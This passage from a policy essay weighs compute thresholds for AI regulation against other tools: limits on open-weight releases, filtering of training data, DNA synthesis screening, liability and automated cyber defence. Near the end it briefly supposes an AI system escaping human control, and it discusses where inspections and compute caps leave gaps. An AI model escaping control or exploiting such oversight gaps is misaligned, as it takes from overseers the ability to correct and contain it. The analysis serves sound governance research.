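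Supporters of thresholds reply that regulators only need FLOP to identify which models deserve a closer look, since the most capable general-purpose models at any given time have usually taken the most compute. This is a reasonably good defense of a high threshold, but a weak one of a low threshold, under which thousands of harmless models would need a closer look. Hooker's argument also weakens the case for the exemption, because if compute is a poor guide to risk, a small training run could still be dangerous.

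### Who gains power from strict control

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting powerful models to a few licensed organisations would concentrate power in those organisations. Barkley and Chinault argue that limits on what hardware people may own could leave them dependent on centralised cloud companies.

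Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up in control of a superhuman AI. They would reduce the risk of abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries.

Their answer works only if the regime also stops the largest developers. A government that limited small clusters while companies kept building enormous ones would concentrate power without achieving the halt that was supposed to justify it. The order of regulation therefore matters. While large domestic clusters remain uncapped, a cap on small ones would mainly protect the leading companies from competition and scrutiny. A low limit would slow down university groups and open-source developers, who do some of the independent testing of those companies'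 models.

### Alternatives to controlling compute

Sastry and colleagues support compute governance but think dangerous small-scale uses call for other tools. Those tools act on the model, a physical ingredient, the person responsible or the target.

Governments could restrict the release of dangerous open-weight models. This would reach many small users through a few large developers, since hardly anyone below the thresholds can train a strong model alone. It would not affect models already on private disks, and an American rule would not bind foreign publishers, such as the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3. American courts have treated source code as a form of speech, but they have not settled whether that protection extends to billions of parameters that no human can read. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight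 models but not to restrict them yet.

Developers can also make a model safer before they publish it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did about as well as before on other subjects and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in about half an hour, so hardware is not the barrier. Instead, a user has to find the missing material and know what to do with it. The method fails if somebody supplies the information while using the model.

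Some harms need a physical input, which is often easier to control than computing. Anyone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence, for example, would normally need synthetic DNA. Members of one industry association provide about 80% of the world's commercial capacity to make it, and they check customers and compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. A regulator would have to supervise dozens of suppliers instead of tens of thousands of clusters, and the check would work whichever AI model the customer had used.

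Screening is far from complete. In a 2023 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders they should have stopped. The American screening framework of 2024 applied only to buyers with federal funding. Better software helps. After Microsoft researchers showed that AI-designed proteins could get past screening programs, updated versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, according to a 2025 paper in *Science*. But even perfect screening would cover only one route to one kind of harm, and it would not prevent cyberattacks, which need no laboratory supplies.

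Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, so it places almost no burden on harmless users. It also gives companies a reason to test models before selling them. But someone whose whole wealth is a $500,000 cluster cannot compensate the victims of a pandemic, and a lawsuit would not deter someone who wants to cause one. Open-source developers may also fall outside the rules. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

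Stronger defences have the widest reach because they work against attackers of any size, including foreign governments. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Public health has slower equivalents, such as vaccine stockpiles and better ventilation. Scher and colleagues object that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that attackers may get a head start even where defence eventually wins. The head start is less of a problem with small users, because they usually get a capability months after the large developers. That delay helps a large bank more than a rural hospital that takes a year to update its computers.

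### A dangerous system trained by a small group

All these alternatives are weakest when a small group trains a dangerous system itself. Release limits do not apply if the group never publishes its model. Liability applies only after the harm. DNA screening stops only one use of the system, and defenders can prepare only for capabilities they know about. If the danger is that the system escapes human control, the group may have no harmful intent to deter and may never place a suspicious DNA order that a supplier could refuse.

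Large developers would almost certainly build a general-purpose model years before a lone cluster of sixteen H100s could build a similar one. This delay offers some protection, because governments could base new limits on evidence about a real model. That is the best argument for leaving small users alone now, but it depends on large developers telling the authorities what they find. It also assumes that the authorities could act quickly enough without a register of where the small clusters are.

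Specialised models offer no such warning. Developers can control some of the training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the data for Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA, but it did so voluntarily, and much of the excluded data is public. Compute limits do not solve the problem either. MIRI's draft treaty requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, which could be enough to train a dangerous specialised model. A group with sixteen H100s would need approval for a larger run, but inspectors would not be monitoring it, so even the strictest proposal would rely on the group to request approval.
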